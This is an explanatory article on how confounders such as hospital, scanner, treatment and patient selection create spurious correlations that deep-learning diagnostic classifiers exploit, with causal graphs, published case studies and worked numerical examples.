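# Confounders and Spurious Correlations in Deep-Learning Diagnostic Classifiers, and Causal Adjustment as a Remedy

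## Diagnostic classifiers, confounders and causal graphs

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that estimates from a patient's data how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Many current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers fit to past cases with known diagnoses. Such a network can do well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data but worse on patients from elsewhere. One well-documented reason is confounding, in which the disease is associated in the training data with a particular hospital, scanner, treatment or patient group, and the network learns to rely on the marks this other factor leaves on the image or record. Causal adjustment methods, which machine-learning researchers have borrowed from statistics and epidemiology, aim to remove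 this reliance.

### What a classifier estimates

A diagnostic classifier takes an input X, which may be an image, a clinical note or a row of entries from a patient's record, such as age, blood results and earlier diagnoses. It predicts a diagnosis Y, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe this task as estimating P(Y|X), the probability of each diagnosis given the input. If P(Y = 1|X = x) is 0.3, 30% of patients whose data look like x have the disease.

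To fit the network, developers choose the parameters θ that make its average error on the training cases as small as possible. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, write this as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

where n is the number of training cases, f(x;θ) is the network's output for input x, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the true diagnosis. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation; "ordinary training" will do. A common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3. Nothing in the formula refers to which part of the input the network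 used.

### Confounder, spurious correlation and shortcut

A study of chest X-rays shows how these three terms differ. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens often differed between the hospitals.

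The hospital is the **confounder** (Z), a variable that affects the image or record and also either causes the diagnosis or shares a common cause with it. The hospital determines the token and the image processing. It is probably linked to pneumonia through how ill the patients were, since most Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

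The association between token style and pneumonia is a **spurious correlation**. It exists in the training data but does not come from the disease, and it can differ in other data.

A **shortcut** is a decision rule, learned by a network, that relies on a spurious correlation instead of signs of the disease, such as "raise the probability of pneumonia when the image has Mount Sinai's marks". *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a spurious correlation can be present in the data without the classifier using it, and that being able to identify the hospital from a network's internal features does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. Most regions of the image were enough on their own, whether or not they contained the token.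 This result shows that the pneumonia network could have learned a shortcut, but further evidence is needed to show that it did.

Papers use these words much more loosely. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, found researchers using all three, and a fourth term, "Clever Hans behaviour", for the same problem, usually without definitions. The fourth term refers to a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. Some papers use "confounder" for the token itself. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for its causal meaning, so that the hospital is the confounder and the token only a trace of it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists the terms as alternative names for one phenomenon.

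For diagnosis, it is safer to define a shortcut by the information a rule uses than by how the rule performs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts by performance, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Zech and colleagues describe a case this definition would miss. A network might learn that images from portable scanners are more likely to show pneumonia, and the rule might hold across hospitals because doctors everywhere use portable scanners for the sickest patients. The network would then pass a test in a new hospital while giving doctors little information beyond what their choice of scanner already implied.

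### Causal graphs and blocked paths

Whether a variable is a confounder depends on what causes what, which researchers show in a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow A → B means that setting A to different values, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of B's values. No sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. Castro and colleagues stress that a missing arrow is also a strong assumption, because it rules out any direct effect.

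A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path transmits an association between the variables at its ends depends on the variables in between. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share a value of it, such as patients aged 70. The arrows at a middle variable can be arranged in three ways.

| Arrangement | Example | Without conditioning on the middle variable | After conditioning on it |
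|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | pneumonia → fluid in the lung → white patch on the X-ray | open | blocked |
| Fork, A ← B → C | grey hair ← age → heart disease | open | blocked |
| Collider, A → B ← C | pneumonia → hospital admission ← hip fracture | blocked | open |

Confounding has the structure of a fork, in which one variable influences two others. For example, age contributes to both grey hair and heart disease, so the two are correlated in the whole population. Among people of the same age, however, grey hair provides no further information about heart disease.

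Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two variables, can make those variables associated even when they are otherwise independent. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people 10% have pneumonia and 10% have a hip fracture, independently of each other, and that the hospital admits everyone with either condition and nobody else. It admits 190 people. Of the 100 with a fracture, 10 have pneumonia. The other 90 patients all have pneumonia, since they were admitted without a fracture. Selecting only admitted patients has made two independent conditions strongly associated. A dataset made up only of such patients conditions on admission, which is the collider here, whether its makers intend it or not. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025), which sets out these rules, known as d-separation, notes that conditioning on a consequence of the collider, such as the hospital bill, also opens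 the path.

On a longer path, one blocked variable is enough to block the whole.

A backdoor path from a variable X to a variable Y is a path that starts with an arrow pointing into X. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gives the example smoking ← genotype → lung cancer, where a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to develop lung cancer. Such a path produces an association between X and Y that is not part of X's effect on Y. In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) describe a drug trial with the path drug ← income and social position → body weight → recovery. The trial recorded weight but not social position. Conditioning on weight still blocks the path, so the analyst does not need data on the common cause. Their general test, the backdoor criterion, requires that the chosen variables block every backdoor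 path and that none of them is a consequence of X.

In the X-ray example, the corresponding path is image ← hospital ← severity of illness → pneumonia, and conditioning on the hospital blocks it. But the arrow from pneumonia also points into the image, which makes it harder to apply the criterion directly to diagnosis.

### Observing and intervening

Ordinary conditional probability describes what to expect after observing something, whereas Pearl's notation do(x) represents setting a variable to x from outside. On the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow into the variable and leaves the others in place.

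Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain the difference with ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both are higher in hot weather. Some invented numbers make it concrete. Let half of all days be hot. Ice cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool days. A violent crime occurs on 60% of hot days and 20% of cool days, whatever the shops sell. Of the days with high sales, 80% are hot, so

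P(crime | high sales) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

For days with low sales the same calculation gives 0.28. High sales are therefore a useful sign of a day with crime. Now suppose the city gives ice cream away every day. Sales no longer depend on the weather, half the days are hot as before, and

P(crime | do(high sales)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

Closing every ice cream shop would also give 0.40, so sales have no effect on crime. The second calculation averages over the distribution of weather across all days, which is a simple case of the adjustment formula.

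Both quantities are correct, but they answer different questions. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses P(y|x) for questions such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom, and P(y|do(x)) for questions such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Diagnosis looks like the first kind of question, so it is not obvious how do(x) would help with it.

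Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which variables need adjustment. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, rejects defining a confounder as anything associated with both X and Y, because a variable midway along the causal path from X to Y meets that definition without confounding anything. Researchers have to draw the arrows in the causal graph from knowledge of how the data came about, and a larger sample does not correct a wrong arrow.

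The direction of the arrow between image and diagnosis also matters. Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, as when a network learns to reproduce the tumour outlines that radiologists draw after looking at a scan. Anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effect, as when a network predicts biopsy-confirmed skin cancer from the look of the lesion that the cancer produced.

### Testing and distribution shift

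Developers usually set aside a random part of their data and test the finished network on it. This is in-distribution testing, because the test and training cases come from the same distribution. Out-of-distribution testing uses data from a different distribution, for example from a new hospital. Geirhos and colleagues show why the choice matters with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, each shape always appeared in the same two corners, and the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would each succeed on an in-distribution test. The network did no better than random guessing on test pictures in which position no longer indicated the shape, so it had learned the rule based on position.

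The usual score for a diagnostic classifier is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 50% on average, and perfect ranking scores 100%.

The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows how much AUROC depends on which patients are in the test set. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data and about 20% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, therefore gives an AUROC of roughly 50% + (91% − 20%)/2, or 86%. Zech and colleagues measured 86.1% for such a rule on their test images. Their network, trained on images from both hospitals, reached 93.1% on the pooled test set but 81.5% on images from a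 third institution, in Indiana.

Much of the gap between 93.1% on the pooled test set and 81.5% on Indiana's X-rays seems to come from the pooled set, where telling the hospitals apart raised the score. The same network scored 80.5% on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 73.3% on the NIH images alone, where identifying the hospital could not help rank the images. Neither score is higher than Indiana's, so the gap does not show that the network performed worse on Indiana's X-rays. The Indiana estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.5% to 88.5%, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

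Data can differ between training and use in several ways. The first five rows below follow Castro and colleagues, who treat the patient's true anatomy as a variable separate from the image.

| Type of shift | Prediction task | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | causal | how common each kind of anatomy is | older patients |
| Annotation | causal | the label that a given image receives | another grading policy |
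| Prevalence | anticausal | how common the disease is | more cases per healthy control |
| Manifestation | anticausal | how the disease alters the anatomy | a disease that damages different tissue |
| Acquisition | either | how a given anatomy appears in the image | another scanner or protocol |
| Confounding | either | how common the disease is at each value of the confounder | pneumonia rates that differ by hospital in a new way |

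A model that has learned P(Y|X) well remains valid under population shift, provided the training data covered the new kinds of patient. Annotation shift has no general remedy, and a hospital may have to relabel some of its data.

Confounding shift is the type of distribution shift that makes shortcuts based on a confounder fail. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) defines it as P_train(Y|Z) ≠ P_test(Y|Z), where Z is the institution that a text came from. The paper isolates this shift by holding constant the share of cases from each institution and the overall rate of positive cases. Confounding shift can therefore occur without a change in overall prevalence. For example, two hospitals might contribute equal numbers of images, with pneumonia in 9% of images at the first and 1% at the second. If the two rates swap after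 training, the overall rate is still 5%, but the AUROC of a rule that ranks patients by hospital alone falls from 71% to 29%, well below chance.

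## How medical data tie a diagnosis to hospital, scanner and treatment

A hospital's marks on an image can mislead a network only if the hospital is associated with the diagnosis in the training data. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort the ways in which such an association arises. They divide the content of an image into signs of the disease and traces of the group to which the patient belongs. The group may be a hospital, whose scanner leaves artefacts, or a population group, whose members differ in skin colour or bone density. A dataset has no bias, in their sense, if

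$$P(Y \mid \text{signs}, \text{traces}) = P(Y \mid \text{signs}),$$

which means that the traces add nothing to what the signs already reveal about the diagnosis.

The equation does not hold when a causal path connects the group to the disease, to how the disease looks, or to how people label it. Jones and colleagues call these prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Difference that a classifier should use | Difference that it should not use |
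|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | how common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age | unequal access to skin clinics distorts the disease rates of racial groups in the data |
| Presentation | how the disease looks | breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Annotation | how doctors or software assign the label | doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | labelling software reads reports less accurately in one language |

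Researchers cannot distinguish the causal structures of the two examples in each row by analysing the data alone, so they have to ask whether the difference will still exist where doctors use the classifier. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a network that estimates age from a brain scan and raises the probability of the disease for older patients is using sound information. Only the differences in the last column produce spurious correlations. The ultrasound example is the hardest to repair. A network trained on such data learns to read the same disease differently depending on each region's scanner artefacts, and Jones and colleagues doubt there is any general remedy except collecting better data.

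### Pooling sources with different disease rates

Combining data from several hospitals, whether images or clinical notes, gives developers more cases, but the disease may be more common at one hospital than at another. To isolate the effect of this difference in prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five artificial cohorts from their Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new images from the same two hospitals, with the same shares, and on the images from Indiana.

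| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on pooled test images | AUROC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The pooled score rose as the hospital predicted the diagnosis better, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. With equal rates, the network scored almost the same on pooled and Indiana images. With unequal rates, the pooled score was significantly higher than the Indiana score in all four cohorts. Unequal rates may also have made the networks worse at classifying Indiana's images, but this is less certain. The Indiana scores fell by about 3 to 9 points, but Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that each score's 95% confidence interval extends roughly 9 or 10 points either side.

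DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that early in the pandemic, many developers trained their published networks on COVID-19 images from one source pooled with negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The path is image ← source → inclusion in the dataset ← COVID-19. Inclusion is a collider, and the developers conditioned on it by taking only positive patients from one source and only negative patients from the other.

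DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive images, from 262 patients, came from a public collection of journal figures and pictures from websites. Its negative images were the 112,120 NIH X-rays, all taken before the pandemic. Networks trained on this dataset did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be less confounded, because its positive and negative images came from the same region and were published by the same research team. Yet networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on their own test images and poorly on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period.

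A fall in performance can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two of them. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so the original network's complexity did not cause it. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, whereas many positive images in the other dataset came from publications, which tend to show visible disease. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

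They also swapped the left/right markers of one COVID-19 image and one negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their earlier value for the positive image. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had so large an effect. This single pair shows that the marker can dominate a prediction, but not how much of the overall score depended on markers. Some of the score that remained on the Spanish data may also have come from shortcuts, since networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets.

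### Scanners, ink and blood tests chosen on suspicion

The problem persists within a single hospital, because a hospital uses different equipment for different patients. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was present in 41.1% of portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two departments apart, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners, whose images the hospital's archive stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually. Here the path is image ← scanner ← department ← severity of illness → pneumonia.

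Sometimes a doctor chooses the scanner because they suspect the disease that the network is supposed to find. The causal path is then disease → symptoms → doctor's suspicion → scanner → image. The scanner is a consequence of the disease, so it is not a confounder. It does predict the diagnosis, but a network that relies on it will fail at a hospital that uses the same scanner for everyone.

Ink on the skin can also reflect a doctor's suspicion. Doctors often draw around a mole with a surgical pen, and they may do so more often when it looks dangerous, which gives the path melanoma → suspicious appearance → ink → image. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined how gentian violet ink affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis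 training* (2019), Julia Winkler of the University of Heidelberg and colleagues found that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly increased the number of harmless moles it classified as melanoma.

That result shows that the network responded to ink. The usual explanation, that melanomas had ink around them more often in its training images, is an inference. Whether ink is informative depends on which patients are in the dataset. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept images with ink because doctors had to remove every lesion in its data, so the ink could not separate harmless moles from melanomas. The study acknowledged that doctors might still have outlined the thicker melanomas more often.

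In patient records, the order for a test can reveal what the doctor suspected. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a blood test for heart damage only when they strongly suspect a heart attack, and 30% of the patients they test have had one. A second hospital tests everybody with chest pain, and 5% have had one. A network trained at the first hospital can learn to assign a higher probability of a heart attack to any patient with a test result, whatever the result is. At the second hospital, where everybody with chest pain has a result, the same rule produces many false alarms.

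Medical records often reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' health. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), which predicts complications from 39 laboratory measurements, notes that doctors test patients more often as the disease becomes more severe and the treatment more complex, and often order tests because they suspect a problem. Routine panels rarely include all 39 measurements, so the researchers trained a separate network to estimate the missing ones. Filling these gaps did not fully hide from the prediction network which measurements doctors had ordered.

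### Devices of the same model

A diagnosis can also become associated with a device when nobody chooses the device because of a patient's condition. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists MRI scanner manufacturer among the known sources of shortcuts, and adds that networks can use cues too subtle for people to see. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether such cues distinguish even devices of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light, which lets doctors map blood and oxygen. The clinical images came from two devices and showed the calves of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood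 supply to the legs.

The researchers first corrected the images for broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in depth. A network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 100%. On patches only 3 mm across, the AUROC was 98% with all the wavelengths of light and 74% with one. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 77%.

In the full dataset the disease was about equally common on both devices, so Bender and colleagues could create an association of any strength between device and disease by selecting patients. They measured the strength with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. If each device supplies half of the images and half of the people have the disease, a coefficient of size 0.5 means that 75% of the people on one device have the disease, compared with 25% on the other. Networks trained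 at this strength did well on test data with the same or a stronger association, but their AUROC dropped as the association in the test data weakened and then reversed. Networks trained without the association performed about equally well on every test set. Bias was already visible at 0.25, which corresponds to rates of 62.5% and 37.5%. Networks trained at the maximum strength predicted the disease from the device alone.

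The researchers imposed these associations, so the experiment does not measure how often they occur in practice. Bender and colleagues expect them in studies across several hospitals, through the path image ← device ← hospital → type of patient → disease. In a small dataset, chance could also produce a coefficient large enough to matter. Even a study with a single device is at risk if it recruits patients first and healthy volunteers later, because the device's sensors wear out and its software changes. The two devices were different versions of the model, and only one carried the European CE mark, so some of the difference between them may come from the version. Still, these images encoded device identity more strongly than the patient's sex. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had investigated sex as a source of shortcuts in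 the same technique.

### Traces and effects of treatment

Images taken after treatment has begun often show the treatment. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The path is pneumothorax → treatment → drain on the image. Like a scanner chosen because doctors suspected the disease, the drain is a consequence of the disease. It is a poor basis for diagnosis because patients who have not yet been diagnosed do not have a drain.

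*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain, then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 87% overall, 94% for cases with a drain and 77% for cases without one. The overall score therefore mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, even though the patients without a drain are the ones for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

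The difference between 94% and 77% does not by itself prove that the network was detecting tubes, because doctors may insert drains mainly for large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supplies more direct evidence. Its classifiers assigned a higher probability of pneumothorax to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, and the pattern held for both men and women. The size of the pneumothorax cannot explain the higher probability in patients who did not have one.

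The NIH labels count some images taken after treatment as positive, and researchers still have to work around this. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested newer models that process both images and text, therefore repeated its main test on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

Treatment can make a dangerous condition look harmless in medical records. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because they received earlier and more intensive care. They tended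 to seek help sooner, and doctors, who regarded pneumonia in these patients as very dangerous, treated it aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care.

The do notation makes the error explicit. The records could be used to estimate P(death | asthma), which was low because of the care these patients received. To decide whether to send a patient home, doctors need P(death | asthma, do(home treatment)), which could be much higher. A hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low.

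Neural networks were the most accurate method in the project, but the team judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that in a later, more transparent type of model, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death from pneumonia. The abstract expresses the belief that the 1990s neural network had learned these patterns too, without anyone knowing. That is plausible, since the network learned from records that contained them, but it is not a direct finding about the network.

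According to the abstract, whether such a pattern is right or wrong also depends on how it is used. The asthma rule is safe for forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die under existing care, but it becomes dangerous when the forecast determines the care.

### Who enters the dataset

A dataset contains only patients whom someone chose to examine and whose data someone chose to keep. Castro and colleagues distinguish three cases according to what this selection depends on. If it depends only on the image, the probability of a diagnosis given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same in the selected data, although some kinds of image become rare or disappear. If it depends only on the diagnosis, the disease becomes more or less common in the dataset than in the population. If it depends on both, or on causes of both, it can create an association that does not exist in the population, because inclusion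 is then a collider.

In skin cancer datasets, this selection results from ordinary medical practice. The most reliable label for melanoma comes from a biopsy, but doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. A dataset with biopsy labels therefore leaves out most harmless-looking lesions, which a classifier used for screening will constantly have to classify.

The choice of whom to X-ray can link a hospital to a disease even when the disease is equally common among every hospital's patients. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 people with a cough, of whom 50 have pneumonia. The first X-rays everyone, so 5% of its images come from people with pneumonia. The second X-rays only people who seem seriously ill, 45 with pneumonia and 95 without, so its rate is 32%. Including only X-rayed patients in the data opens the path image ← hospital → decision to X-ray ← severity of illness ← pneumonia.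 Referral habits may therefore explain part of a large gap in disease rates between two datasets.

Researchers often exclude patients whose records contain too little data, which can select for sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the amount of data in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care with the physical status class that anaesthetists assign. Class 1 is a healthy patient and class 4 is one with a life-threatening illness. Patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Requiring ten days of laboratory results, for example, would therefore remove mainly healthy people. A network trained on the remaining records would have few examples of the patients it most needs to recognise as healthy.

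Small errors in selecting patients can also matter. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared automatic selection of pneumonia patients from records with a carefully checked reference. The simple automatic method came close to the reference overall, but mistakes on a minority of cases substantially shifted the death rate. A narrower definition of the patient group improved the result but could introduce new biases that would be hard to estimate.

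Patients who survive longer also leave more data, so they contribute more training examples. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* limits the number of examples per patient for this reason, but describes the limit as only a partial correction. Its data came from a university hospital with unusually complex cases and included no healthy people.

### Labels that follow different rules

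Hospitals can also differ in what they count as a case. This creates the path image ← hospital → labelling rule → recorded diagnosis, even if the disease itself is equally common at every hospital.

In the pneumonia study, the gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH probably reflects differences in labelling as well as in how ill the patients were. Zech and colleagues labelled the Mount Sinai images with a program they had trained on 405 hand-labelled radiology reports. It counted an image as positive when the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The NIH labels came from a different program with stricter criteria, and in Indiana people assigned the labels after reading the reports. Zech and colleagues believe that either the labelling or the patients' health could produce a large gap, but they lacked the patient details to separate the two.

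Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's conclusion may depend on blood tests and other information that is not in the image. If radiologists at one hospital routinely see that information and radiologists at another do not, similar images can receive different labels when the labels are taken from their reports.

Jones and colleagues describe how language could have the same effect. Suppose a program labels X-rays from reports in English and Spanish, and makes more mistakes in Spanish because it learned mostly from English text. A network trained on the images is not given the reports, but it can recognise the scanners of the Spanish-speaking hospitals and learn to reproduce the mistakes. The usual test would not reveal this, because the test labels contain the same mistakes and the network scores higher by matching them. To measure how well the network detects the disease, researchers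 may have to relabel the images under a single rule.

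## Why training makes a network use the confounder

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, in which a program estimates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the average loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. If pneumonia is more common in images with a certain metal token, raising the network's output for images with the token lowers the loss, just as raising it for images with fluid in the lung does. The size of the reduction depends on how well the feature predicts the training labels, regardless of why it predicts them.

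### Omitted-variable bias

Linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, shows exactly how much weight a feature gains from a confounder. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, start from a label y that depends on a feature x and a confounder z:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random error. Suppose the analyst leaves z out, perhaps because nobody recorded it. If z is linearly related to x, so that

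$$z = \delta_0 + \delta_1 x + \tau$$

with τ another random error, then substituting this expression for z gives

$$y = (\beta_0 + \beta_2\delta_0) + (\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta_1)\,x + (\varepsilon + \beta_2\tau).$$

The weight on x has changed from β₁ to β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term, β₂δ₁, is the omitted-variable bias. It is the product of the confounder's association with the label (β₂) and its association with the feature (δ₁), so it disappears if either is zero. A metal token has no bearing on pneumonia, so β₁ = 0, but a regression that leaves out the hospital will still give the token a weight of β₂δ₁.

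This weight is correct for predicting y in data like the training data, but it becomes wrong when β₂ changes, as it does under confounding shift. Landeiro and Culotta describe a hypothetical program that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. In the training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so words typical of women get large positive weights. If only 10% of the women among the new users smoke, the same words wrongly push predictions toward smoking, even though women write exactly as they did before.

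### Two hospitals and a scanner mark

A small invented example shows that the same thing happens without assuming linearity. Real data can have the same properties as this example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows tissue slides with a pink cast from one hospital and a more purple cast from another, and points out that a hospital doing mainly preventive examinations would supply mostly healthy tissue.

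Suppose that two hospitals, A and B, each supply half of the training images. The disease is present in 90% of the patients at A and 10% of those at B. A network can read two features from each image:

- a true sign, which matches the disease status of 80% of patients at both hospitals (it is present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy);
- a scanner mark, which depends only on the hospital and matches it 90% of the time (it is present on 90% of A's images and 10% of B's).

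Of the patients with the disease, 90% come from A and 10% from B, so

P(mark | disease) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

For healthy patients the same calculation gives 0.18. The mark therefore matches the diagnosis in 82% of the training images, slightly more often than the sign does.

When the mark and the sign disagree, Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease. Half of all the patients are sick, so the overall rates cancel, and among patients with the same disease status the mark and the sign are independent. For an image with the mark but without the sign,

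$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{mark, no sign}) = \frac{0.82 \times 0.2}{0.82 \times 0.2 + 0.18 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.164}{0.308} \approx 0.53.$$

The probability of disease is 0.47 for an image with the sign but without the mark, 0.95 if both are present, and 0.05 if both are absent. With a cut-off of 0.5, the most accurate classifier for the training data follows the mark whenever the two disagree. When they agree, the mark alone leads to the same diagnosis, so the sign never changes the result.

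| Disease rates at A and B | Accuracy of the best training-set classifier | Accuracy of the sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (training) | 82% | 80% |
| 50% and 50% (disease and hospital unlinked) | 50% | 80% |
| 10% and 90% (swapped) | 18% | 80% |

The regression formula gives the same result. Once the hospital is known, the mark adds no information about the disease, so β₁ = 0. The disease rate differs by 0.8 between the hospitals (β₂), and the share of images from A differs by 0.8 between images with and without the mark (δ₁). The product is 0.64, the difference between 0.82 and 0.18. If the disease rates are equal, β₂ and the product are zero. If the disease rates are swapped, the product is −0.64.

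Training would continue after the network had learned to use the sign perfectly, because also using the mark would lower the loss a good deal further. A network that gives every patient a probability of 50% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The best use of the sign alone lowers this to 0.50, and the best use of the mark alone to 0.47. A network that uses both reaches 0.35. On the swapped data, its loss would be 1.01, worse than giving everyone 50%.

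The 90% rate matters because the mark predicts the diagnosis better than the sign only if the disease rate is above 87.5% at A and correspondingly below 12.5% at B. With rates of 85% and 15%, the mark matches the diagnosis 78% of the time, and the best classifier follows the sign. But the mark still affects the estimated risk. Among patients without the sign, the best estimate is 47% with the mark and 7% without it.

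### Easily extracted features

This calculation assumes that training finds the best classifier for the data, and that the mark and the sign are equally easy to extract from an image. In practice, networks tend to first learn features that are simple functions of the input and to keep relying on them, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A network may therefore rely on a scanner mark even when the true sign is the better predictor.

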